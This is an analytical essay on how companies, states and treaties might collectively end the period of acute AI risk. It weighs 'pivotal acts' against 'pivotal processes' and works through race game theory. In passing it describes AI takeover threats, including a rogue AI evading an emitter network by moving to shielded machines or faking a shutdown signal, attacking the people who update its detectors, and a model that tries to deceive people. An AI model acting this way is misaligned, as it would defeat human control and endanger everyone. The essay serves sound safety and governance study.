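# Pivotal processes: collective routes to ending the period of acute AI risk

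## What a pivotal process is and what it must achieve

A pivotal process is a set of actions by many companies, states and institutions that together give the world lasting protection against catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), without any one of them imposing it on the rest. The idea comes from a debate among researchers who think that future AI systems could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. If they are right, one developer building its systems safely is not enough, because another developer, elsewhere or a few years later, may not. Protection would require some change to the world as a whole, and the researchers disagree about who should make that change and how.

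The acute risk period is the time when someone could build AI that causes an irreversible global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. (*Acute Risk Period*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the debate, defines the period more broadly and includes nuclear war.) An early plan for ending it appeared in a fundraising appeal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Reasoning backwards from a good long-run future, MIRI (2017) argued that people would first need a stable period in which to work out what they want without rushing, and that this could not begin until the acute risk was over. MIRI thought the most likely way to get there was through a single project with a lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. The project would build a system with the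 bare minimum of capabilities, make sure it was aligned (that it reliably did what its builders intended), and use it to automate the few engineering tasks that would be enough to end the danger. MIRI considered other paths less likely but still worth some of the world's resources.

That project would carry out a pivotal act, a single large action by one actor that would end the acute risk period. The standard example, from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. LessWrong's entry on the term defines it strictly, using the analogy of a deck of cards in which a red ace is a good outcome and a black ace a catastrophe. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, but one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is not, though it is still highly desirable. The entry also excludes contributions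 to large common pools, such as friendlier relations between countries, on the grounds that almost any work is "relevant" to a pool that size.

A pivotal process consists entirely of contributions to a shared effort. No single law or chip control in it would count as pivotal, so the strict standard has to apply to the combined effect of all the contributions. Anyone who defends the idea has to show that this combined effect would end the period of acute AI risk, not just improve the odds by a percentage point or two.

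### Critch's case for a distributed process

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made the case for pivotal processes in two posts in 2022. The first, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022), criticized an argument he had heard from dozens of people. According to that argument, AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it with great care. If the first group to build AGI succeeds in aligning it but lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe version. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the hardware of all the others.

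Critch accepted both premises with one amendment, that the world rather than the group would be allowing the other projects to continue. The job of withdrawing that permission would then also belong to the world, so the conclusion no longer follows. Critch expected that, well before AGI, a company would have surprising capabilities it could show to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders could then help put regulation in place.

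Critch also thought that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm, years before anyone can act on it. A laboratory with such a plan has to recruit people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards everyone else. Other institutions keep their distance, and colleagues start to suspect each other of losing commitment to the plan. If the laboratory obtains a powerful technology, it feels pressure to use it before competitors can respond. Staff who leave tell rival companies about the plan, and those companies race harder because they now have reason to fear for their property and even their safety. Critch did want humanity to have emergency means of shutting down a runaway AI, such as devices that disable electronics with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, but he did not want AI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

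Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed the alternative and introduced terms for it. A pivotal outcome is a state of the world in which the acute risk period is over, however the world reached it. He gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and connected household devices, is far more secure, and a network of pulse emitters is ready to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of this. The same outcome could also come about through a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each did a part, with some designing and building the emitters and others installing them in their own jurisdictions.

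He argued that the distributed route is safer because it can proceed piecemeal and doesn't have to change the whole world at once. He also thought it easier, because it doesn't repeatedly alarm people about a small group with drastic plans for everyone else, and laboratories don't have to recruit people who think like villains. He conceded that involving more actors makes coordination harder, and he did not say that humanity would manage it. He also asked readers to assume that the immune system would be enough, while admitting that it needed much more detail. Yudkowsky replied that the proposal was too vague for anyone to judge whether it was less frightening than his own.

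Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, came to a similar view in the same month. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he pointed out that a company with enough hard power to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thought no particular act needs to be pivotal. Aligned AI systems can lower the risk by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating the danger convincingly, and by using up opportunities that an unaligned system might have used to grow. But he also considered "don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy problem, because it requires a kind of geopolitical coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to defect was much smaller.

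Both men have a good case about the comparative dangers, though it rests on predictions about how laboratories and states would behave, not on observed cases. It shows at most that a process has fewer bad side effects than an act, not that a process would achieve its goal. Piecemeal change also leaves some places exposed for longer. While half of the emitters are missing, the places without them are as exposed as before, a drawback Critch did not dwell on.

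### Ending a threat and managing it

The claim to test is that many partial actions, none of them decisive, can together end the acute risk period. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, contains a simple model that shows how demanding this is. In the model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it can build or deploy safely. Every developer whose systems could do irreversible damage has to keep its frontier inside its safety range, and a careful developer cannot do this for a careless one.

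AI companies now vary widely in how much care they take. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, put Anthropic first and gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. Mistral came last, although the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety. The grades don't measure whether a company's systems could cause a catastrophe, but they give reason to doubt that good practice at the top companies will spread to all the others by itself.

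The protection also has to last. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains a condition from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* that the yearly risk of existential catastrophe must either keep falling or be extremely low and roughly stable, because small risks compound. If the yearly risk is a constant r, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37%. At 0.1%, it is about 90% for a century but 37% for a thousand years. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all future time stays below 2%.

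Managing a threat means keeping its probability low through continuing effort, so that the danger returns if the effort lapses, while ending it means reaching a state in which safety no longer depends on that effort. The EA Forum's *Existential security* entry similarly distinguishes avoiding immediate failure from making eventual failure impossible. A ban on large AI training runs, enforced by inspectors, would manage the threat from AI but not end it, because people would still know how to build the systems and a later government could stop the inspections. Defences good enough to limit a rogue system to local damage would come much closer to ending the threat.

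In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Chris Leong proposed a workable standard he called "endgame", in which AI no longer poses more than a negligible existential risk, and this stays true permanently or at least until people have had time to plan the future carefully. This seems the right bar for a pivotal process. It allows for managing the threat without fully ending it, provided the management is reliable and lasts a long time, and it excludes a temporary lull.

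### Four tests

Any law, agreement or company policy that might form part of the process faces four tests: coverage, strength, speed and durability.

Coverage means which actors the mechanism binds. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that several exercise together. A company ahead of its rivals can "burn" its lead by slowing down to work on safety, but it gains no more time than the length of that lead. If a company drops out of the race, the others continue. A national law binds every company inside the country but none outside it, so foreign competition becomes an argument against the law. Such gaps also encourage fragmentation, in which rules differ between jurisdictions and activity moves to where they are weakest.

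A mechanism's strength depends on whether it can stop a developer who wants to continue. A duty to publish a safety policy does not do this by itself. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to go much further and make it illegal for a company to proceed with AI that might kill everyone until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards, with a written case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. A rule like that could stop an unwilling developer.

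The required speed is harder to specify, because nobody knows the deadline. It may well fall before anyone builds a catastrophic system. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper for a workshop on technical AI governance, analyses developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI even if they wanted to. If such developments come before a catastrophic system does, a process that needs governments has to be in place before they happen.

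Durability is how long the mechanism keeps working. Some threats to it are political. A rule-maker may come to serve the interests of those it regulates (capture), or governments or companies may weaken, delay or drop a commitment over time (erosion). Other threats are technical, and for limits on compute (the computing power that trains or runs AI) they can be roughly quantified. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Suppose the leading developer pauses and a rogue project has a tenth of its compute. The project needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3, halvings to catch up, which takes a little over two years. With a hundredth of the compute, it needs about four and a half years. The confidence interval on the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, so the wait in the first case could be anywhere from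 less than a year and a half to nearly four years. A pause would probably slow this kind of progress, while AI that automates research could speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of nations could use compute limits to hold off world-ending systems for at least a few years, but he sees a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to doing so for decades.

No mechanism has to pass all four tests alone. A fragile mechanism that can be set up quickly can provide protection until a slower, more durable one is ready. But strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. Strict rules for nearly every developer in the world still fail if one of the few they don't cover can cause the catastrophe.

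### What the parts supply and how they fit together

The tests measure how well a mechanism works but do not define its purpose. Carlsmith names three "security factors" that determine whether a civilisation keeps its AI within the safety range. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, including better control over an AI system's motivations and the "hardening" of the outside world against attack. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and predict how dangerous a given line of development is, through tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts and structured safety arguments. Capability restraint means slowing, limiting or stopping the development of more capable AI for the sake of safety.

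Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition through a dark cave in which patches of slime release poison gas when touched. A heat-lamp that melts the slime represents safety progress, a weak flashlight that reveals it represents risk evaluation, and the explorers' ability to stand still until the way is clear represents capability restraint. One factor cannot replace another. For example, explorers who can stand still but have no lamp will eventually run out of patience with the slime still in their way.

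Each mechanism of a pivotal process supplies a different mix of these factors. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, can begin at once. They publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they respond to finding them. These frameworks contribute mainly to risk evaluation. In a race to the top, competitors copy these practices and try to outdo each other. Developers may also slow down together if each would rather hold back as long as the others do. National laws can then bind companies that would not have volunteered, and controls on AI chips give governments a physical way to constrain projects that ignore the law. Agreements between states need verification, meaning technical or human checks that each party is complying.

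AI might strengthen each of these parts, for example by doing safety research or helping to monitor an agreement. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve the security factors but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity. He is unsure that the world will benefit from such a spot, and especially doubts that it would last long. The purpose of restraint is then to keep frontier AI capabilities within that range while safety research and defences catch up.

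Carlsmith's essay on restraint describes limits that apply again at each new level of capability, rather than one long pause that ends with the problem solved. A procedure is in place for approving the next step once a developer meets the standard for it, and that standard may have to change if unapproved projects are catching up. In this kind of process, restraint manages the threat for some years, but the acute risk period ends only if safety methods and defences improve enough in that time for the world to survive a lapse in restraint.

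## Whether a pivotal process is a plan or only a hope

Critch described the general shape of a pivotal process, using the AI immune system as a placeholder, but did not describe a process that anyone could carry out. Many who replied to him in 2022 objected that the advantages of a process over an act don't matter unless some actual process would work, and that nobody had shown them one.

### The complaint about vagueness

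Yudkowsky's reply to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* consisted mostly of questions. He asked how secure "way more secure" was, and whether Critch meant that AI systems with superhuman skill would rewrite the world's software so that nobody could break into it, even through physical flaws in the chips. He also asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what kind of violence they would use against countries that refused. Yudkowsky said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He thought a proposal could easily sound milder if its author left the frightening parts vague.

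This objection is fair, because Critch's claim was comparative and nobody can compare a known danger with an unspecified one. A network that can disable any computer on Earth needs a great deal of surveillance and force, whoever builds it. Ten governments might have a better claim to build it than one laboratory, but an eleventh government that wanted no part in it would face much the same threat whichever group built it. Another commenter went further and suggested that perhaps nobody could name a route to a pivotal outcome without at least one step outside the range of politically acceptable ideas. If so, processes might still be possible, but they would be less gentle than Critch suggested.

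Rob Bensinger, who then worked at MIRI, was glad to see processes discussed and said people should choose one if it seemed most likely to succeed, but he objected to ruling out acts in advance. He expected that something fairly local and act-like would be necessary, though perhaps less extreme than destroying the world's chips. He also worried that plans with many layers and actors would become like Rube Goldberg machines, with extra parts that make it harder to find the step that is supposed to save the world and to spot its flaws. He thought design by committee would also slow down the careful projects, which he already expected to be slower than the careless ones.

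Bensinger also separated two meanings of "safer". A policy can be less likely to cause a bad outcome, or less likely to be followed by one. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. That reduced the harm from tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Critch's case mainly shows that a pivotal process is less likely to cause harm.

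In a reply to Critch's earlier post, Adam Scherlis argued that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who talk about pivotal acts, he wrote, imagine a world like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most organisations do not. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they have no way to make the United Nations care. Critch had accused these people of a fallacy, but Scherlis thought they were just more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions. He agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action is harmful.

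A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* asked for the debate to start from specific end states. In the standard pivotal act, nobody else has the hardware to build AGI, so it is easy to see why that world would be safe from AGI. The commenter argued that no proposed process had an end state as clear as that, so the abstract advantages of a process were moot. Someone else argued that a process would have to be in place before any developer has an aligned AGI, because that developer could ask the AGI whether to act alone or with others, and the developer's earlier opinions would hardly count. This argument leaves out the damage that Critch expected such opinions to do in the years beforehand, but it is right about the deadline.

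### Sharp turns and small shifts

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, was Critch's best defender in the discussion. He replied to Bensinger that the definition of a pivotal act excludes options worth considering, such as a measure with an 80% chance of making 20% of AI developers a year take safety seriously. He said it also discourages people from asking which small shifts might together move an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that nobody has a reason to leave while the others keep to it.

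Kulveit traced the disagreement to a difference in intuition, which he explained in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). Some curves jump from one value to another, while others are so steep that they only look as if they jump, but have points in between. Researchers who expect true jumps tend to sort AI systems into weak and strong, and actions into weak and pivotal. Researchers who expect steep slopes also expect intermediate systems, such as a model that tries to deceive people but is bad at it. Developers can learn from such a system before they build a more dangerous one. They can test for deception throughout training and halt when the results get worse. Such a system is also evidence that might convince other people.

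Critch hopes to recruit outsiders with evidence, which requires a stage when AI is alarming but not yet lethal.

How long that stage lasts matters more than whether the curve is continuous. One critic of *Continuity Assumptions* imagined a new algorithm that reaches the level of a preschool child after one day of training and superintelligence after two. Progress would be continuous, but nobody would have time to act. Kulveit answered that a developer with sensible monitoring could still stop at around human level, perhaps because everyone had learned to be careful from an earlier, smaller disaster. The critic actually expected the climb to take a year or two, with safety problems too hard to solve in that time and too much competition for a pause. Another reader said the important question is whether the change comes faster than people can effectively respond, which seems right. A legislature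 that needs two years to pass a law could not pass one during a six-month climb, however smooth the climb was.

Bensinger denied that his view rested on a general belief in jumps. He said that AGI is an invention, and that inventions start working at a particular time. He also thought that asking whether history is usually gradual missed the point. He compared a pivotal act to the one key that fits a lock, and said that if survival depends on that key, it doesn't matter how rarely anyone has needed one before. The two men still disagreed widely after the exchange. Kulveit guessed that acts planned as pivotal acts had perhaps a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger guessed that pivotal processes had about the same chance of being how the future is saved, if it is saved.

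If the measure in Kulveit's example wins over a fifth of the remaining careless developers each year, about 11% of the original group (0.8¹⁰) will still be careless after ten years. That would be a remarkable success for most policies, but any one of those developers might build the system that causes the catastrophe. The measure could still be decisive if the developers it has won over give a government enough support to pass a law that binds the rest. Small shifts can add up to a sharp change if together they cross a threshold. People who demand a single decisive action overlook this because each contribution seems negligible on its own. But to answer Scherlis's complaint, whoever proposes a process has to say where the threshold is and why the shifts will reach it.

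Evidence works similarly. According to a comment on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, a shock such as COVID-19 or the release of GPT-3 doesn't make political actors smarter, but it may change their priorities. Someone who had already met FDA officials and had factories, supply chains and trial designs ready would have found it much easier to get a vaccine approved quickly. The same commenter had told many software engineers about the AI models of early 2022 and found that they now saw the technology as dangerous but had no plan for dealing with it. Critch was therefore right that evidence can recruit people, but it can't supply a plan, so somebody has to work one out beforehand.

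### Counting the steps

Bensinger's extra points of failure can make a plan likely to fail even if each step is likely to succeed. Suppose a process has eight necessary steps, and each has a 90% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all eight succeed is 0.9⁸, or 43%. To reach 90% overall, each step would need a success rate of nearly 99%.

Substitutes improve the odds. If there are two independent routes of eight steps, each step is 90% reliable, and either route would be enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.43)², or about 68%. The odds are better still if the same sixteen measures are paired as backups at each step. A step with two independent measures, each 90% reliable, fails only 1% of the time, so the chance that all eight steps succeed is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. This works only if either measure for a step can do the job regardless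 of which measures are used for the other steps.

Some safeguards fall between these cases. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* listed defences the world might need against a hostile AI, including protection against engineered plagues, attacks on the power grid and tricks that start a nuclear war. The commenter called them more or less conjunctive, meaning that nearly all of them have to work, but thought people would probably survive the failure of any one of them (except the defence against microscopic robots). If survival requires that at most one of eight such defences fails, and each independently works 90% of the time, the chance of survival is 0.9⁸ + 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷, or 81%.

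| Arrangement | If each measure works 90% of the time | If each works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Eight steps, all necessary | 43% | 17% |
| Two separate routes of eight steps | 68% | 31% |
| Eight defences, any one of which may fail | 81% | 50% |
| Eight steps, each with its own backup | 92% | 72% |

These figures assume that measures fail independently, and the gains shrink if one event can disable several safeguards at once. A pivotal act also involves several steps, because a laboratory has to build AGI before its rivals, align it, avoid being stopped, carry out the act and make the protection last. If each of these five steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is about 59%. A plan that relies on one project also has few backups if a step fails.

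Much therefore depends on which steps are necessary. A process built on capability restraint seems to require that someone notices a dangerous project before it is finished, and that someone can stop it if its owners refuse to. Both conditions have to hold everywhere such a project could run, until safety methods and defences are good enough. The ways of meeting each condition can mostly substitute for one another. A regulator might learn of a secret training run from chip sales, electricity use, an inspector or an employee who reports it. Some substitutions work in only one direction, though. A law can replace a voluntary promise, but not the reverse, because a promise doesn't bind developers who never made it.

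An additional actor can help or hurt a pivotal process, depending on whether the process needs its cooperation. A fifth intelligence agency looking for secret projects helps, because it may find one that the other four miss. A fifth country able to build dangerous AI hurts, because its government must also comply. If each of the five countries has an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Bensinger's objection applies to the extra country but not to the extra agency. A good process would add monitoring agencies freely and try to limit the number of parties whose refusal could make it fail.

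Technical progress can help keep that number down. A comment on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* describes a trade-off between technical and political ability. Either would be enough on its own if it were unlimited, but any realistic strategy needs some of both. For example, with better defences against rogue AI, a small country's refusal might no longer endanger everyone else.

### What a specified process has to state

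Most of these objections point to something missing from Critch's sketch. Together they suggest what a process must state before anyone can judge whether it would work:

- **End state:** the condition of the world that ends the acute risk period, described precisely enough for observers to tell whether it has arrived.
- **Actors:** who does each part, and why they would agree to do it.
- **Order:** which steps have to come before others, and how far AI can advance before each step is too late.
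- **Enforcement:** who makes an unwilling party comply, and by what means.
- **Triggers:** what evidence starts each step, and who judges that evidence.
- **Failure:** what happens if a step fails, including which substitute takes over.

A process can meet all of these requirements without handing control to one actor or relying on one decisive step.

The immune system meets few of these criteria. It outlines an end state but sets no standard for how secure the internet must be. Critch named states and companies as the actors but gave no reason why a government would accept equipment on its territory that can destroy its own computers. He did not set out an order of steps or discuss enforcement. If a country refuses, the others can only leave a gap in the network or use force against that country, and using force against a state is at least as alarming as a laboratory's attack on its competitors.

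The trigger is the hardest part, because something has to recognise a rogue AI before the emitters can fire. Anonymousaisafety, a commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any recognisable behaviour. A detector would have to distinguish such an AI from human hackers, a spy agency or a researcher testing a network's security. The commenter also believed that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on chemical warheads, so the network would in effect be firing missiles. A false alarm would then be very harmful, especially if the detector was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia.

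The same commenter sketched a design to limit the damage. A cluster of computers would inspect internet traffic, and each could send only alerts in a fixed format to an isolated supervising machine. A break in a computer's regular signals would reveal a crash, and people would review every alert before the system took any action. This would make the system much harder to hack, but the detector could still fail to recognise a rogue AI. Another participant pointed out that an imprecise detector either shuts down far too much or misses its target. A precise one would probably need constant updates to keep up with new AI systems, and a rogue AI could then attack the people and software that supply the updates.

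Critch did not say what should happen if the emitters failed. A rogue AI might move to shielded computers or fake the signal that reports a successful shutdown. A more secure internet would be a partial backup, since an AI confined to a few machines can do less harm. But the security would have to hold against the same AI that had just defeated the emitters.

Critch's example of the immune system shows how several actors could share a task, but it is not yet a plan. Draft treaties now come closer. MIRI researchers published one in 2025 that would limit AI training and provide for inspections and responses to violations. A treaty can specify who inspects whom, but competing governments and companies still need a reason to sign it.

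## Why competitors might slow down together

Competitors will join a slowdown, and stay in it, only if each expects to do better that way than by racing. Many people doubt this is possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a state worried enough about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to want a treaty would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good, so the temptation to break the treaty would be too strong. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, quotes him and replies that this kind of argument gets the incentives wrong.

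### Two games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, although both would have been better off if both had stayed silent.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each does best to go for the stag if the other does, and for a rabbit if the other does that instead. Players in the prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, but each gains by defecting even when sure the other will cooperate.

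Making a treaty work is therefore much harder in a prisoner's dilemma, because the treaty has to change the payoffs with penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs enough when states believe their survival is at stake. In a stag hunt, a treaty only has to convince each side that the other will keep it. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) in *Against racing to AGI*.

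### A worked example

Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. One believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. It would rather lead the resulting world order than live under its rival's, and a joint slowdown leads to something in between.

Carlsmith doesn't put values on these outcomes, so these are only an illustration. Suppose the country values its own order at 1, its rival's at 0.5, a shared one at 0.75 and extinction at 0, and each side wins half the time if both rush. The expected value for the country is the chance of survival multiplied by the average value of the order that follows.

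| | Rival goes slow | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country goes slow** | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| **Country rushes** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35 |

In this table, the country does better by matching its rival's choice. If the rival goes slow, going slow yields 0.675 and rushing yields 0.5. If the rival rushes, rushing yields 0.35 and going slow yields 0.2. If the rival's payoffs mirror these, the game is a stag hunt with two stable outcomes, both going slow or both rushing, because in either case neither side gains by changing course alone.

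A country's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to go slow. Let p be that probability. Going slow is worth 0.675p + 0.2(1 − p), and rushing is worth 0.5p + 0.35(1 − p). Going slow is better when 0.175p > 0.15(1 − p), which means when p is above about 46%. At p = 50%, going slow is only slightly better (0.4375 against 0.425).

The mirror image assumes that each side thinks its own AI is safer, and they can't both be right. If the rival instead accepts Carlsmith's numbers, including that its own AI is more dangerous, it still faces a stag hunt, but it needs only a 21% chance that the other country will go slow to justify going slow itself.

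This becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the risk of extinction after a joint slowdown exceeds one third. Suppose the risk is 40% instead of 10%. A joint slowdown is then worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 from rushing alone, so each side rushes whatever the other does. Above 53%, both sides would prefer a joint race to a joint slowdown, so they would have nothing to negotiate. The incentive to slow down together therefore depends on how much the extra time reduces the risk.

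Competitors can lack a reason to slow down together if the race isn't dangerous enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who always choose safety earn 59 each, while two who never do earn 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Two players who never choose safety therefore earn more than two who always do, unless the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

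Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a general condition for when joint caution is stable between two countries. Coming first is worth A, coming second is worth B, and if either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c. Two careful countries are equally likely to come first, but a careful country beats an accelerating one with probability x, which is less than a half. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If c is smaller than this gain, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if c is larger, joint caution is stable. For example, if x is 20% and A − B is 60, the boundary is at c = 18.

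*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* expresses the boundary as a probability of doom. If winning has value W, doom has value −D and a pause has value zero, building alone has negative expected value once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D). That is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The post was partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who thought deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom was well above 50%, because a country can't retaliate once its rival has switched on an aligned superintelligence. The post points out that the boundary doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose.

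That is correct, but the fear of losing still raises the amount of trust each side needs. If the rival's order in Carlsmith's example is worth 0 instead of 0.5, the game remains a stag hunt, but the country has to be 59% sure that its rival will slow down, instead of 46%.

### Raising the odds that a rival holds back

In a stag hunt, verification and public signals work mainly by raising p. Suppose a country puts the chance that its rival is going slow at 40%, which in the illustration is too low to justify going slow itself. Inspectors then send a report that is twice as likely if the rival is going slow as if it is secretly rushing. The chance rises to 57%, so the country should now go slow, even though the inspectors aren't certain. In a prisoner's dilemma, even certainty would not have helped unless it led to a penalty for rushing.

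Inspection also reduces the harm from misplaced trust, because a country that catches its rival cheating early can still join the race. If that raises its payoff from 0.2 to 0.3, the required probability falls from 46% to 22%.

Signals have to be public, because each side's choice depends on what it thinks the other believes. A government that privately decides to hold back gives its rival no reason to do the same. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to share information until both know the risks and each knows that the other knows. Carlsmith warns that a government that treats its rival's defection as certain gives the rival a reason to defect. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too, which is the preference players have in a stag hunt.

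*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that even firms that care only about profit can hold back. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, it creates a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If this risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, "pacing", in which the firms keep level with safety knowledge, is stable and racing without limit is not. At intermediate risk, both patterns are stable.

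The middle range of disaster rates runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum speed of development, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, the range falls to 0.1 to 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to sustain pacing.

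Secrecy makes it harder for competitors to slow down together. If a firm can hide its internal models for a time L, it can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing may be stable only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten L.

### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model that gives a much less favourable view of information. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A large μ means capability matters more than skipping precautions. Enmity, e, is 0 if teams don't care who wins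 and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero when μ is at least en. The model has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
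|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and more information about each other's capabilities generally make disaster more likely here. Information adds risk because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. If enmity is low and skill matters little, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

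This doesn't refute the case for verification. In this model, someone always builds the AI, and the teams choose their precautions only once, so they can't reward a rival's restraint or punish a lack of it. The information that does harm in the model is about how strong a rival is, whereas players in a stag hunt need to know whether the rival is holding back. An inspector could report that a developer has stayed within a limit without revealing how good its AI systems are, though this would be easier for a limit on computing power than for one on capabilities.

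### Disbelief, numbers and private gains

Some actors don't believe in the danger. Carlsmith concedes that such an actor may rush whatever others do, and may not even want a slowdown that binds everyone. In the illustration, an actor who puts every risk of extinction at zero values a joint slowdown and a joint race equally, at 0.75, so any disadvantage of delay would make it refuse the slowdown. It would also gain by rushing alone. Only evidence of the danger, not reassurance about its rival, could change its mind.

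*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that each fear the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, this fear alone makes every equilibrium a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping immediately is also stable, and at high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can backfire at intermediate trust, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

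A country that is behind may be harder to persuade to pause than one that is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all contest with moderate uncertainty about who would win, the paper's formulas imply that two equal states will race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 0.76 times the value of a safe victory. Between 0.76 and 2.2 times, they face a stag hunt, in which each does better to pause only if the other does. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. If one state has an 80% chance of winning on equal terms, it will pause by itself once the harm reaches 0.27 times the value of a safe victory, but its rival will keep racing until the harm reaches 1.8 times. The paper calls the zone in which only the leader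 pauses "Subversion".

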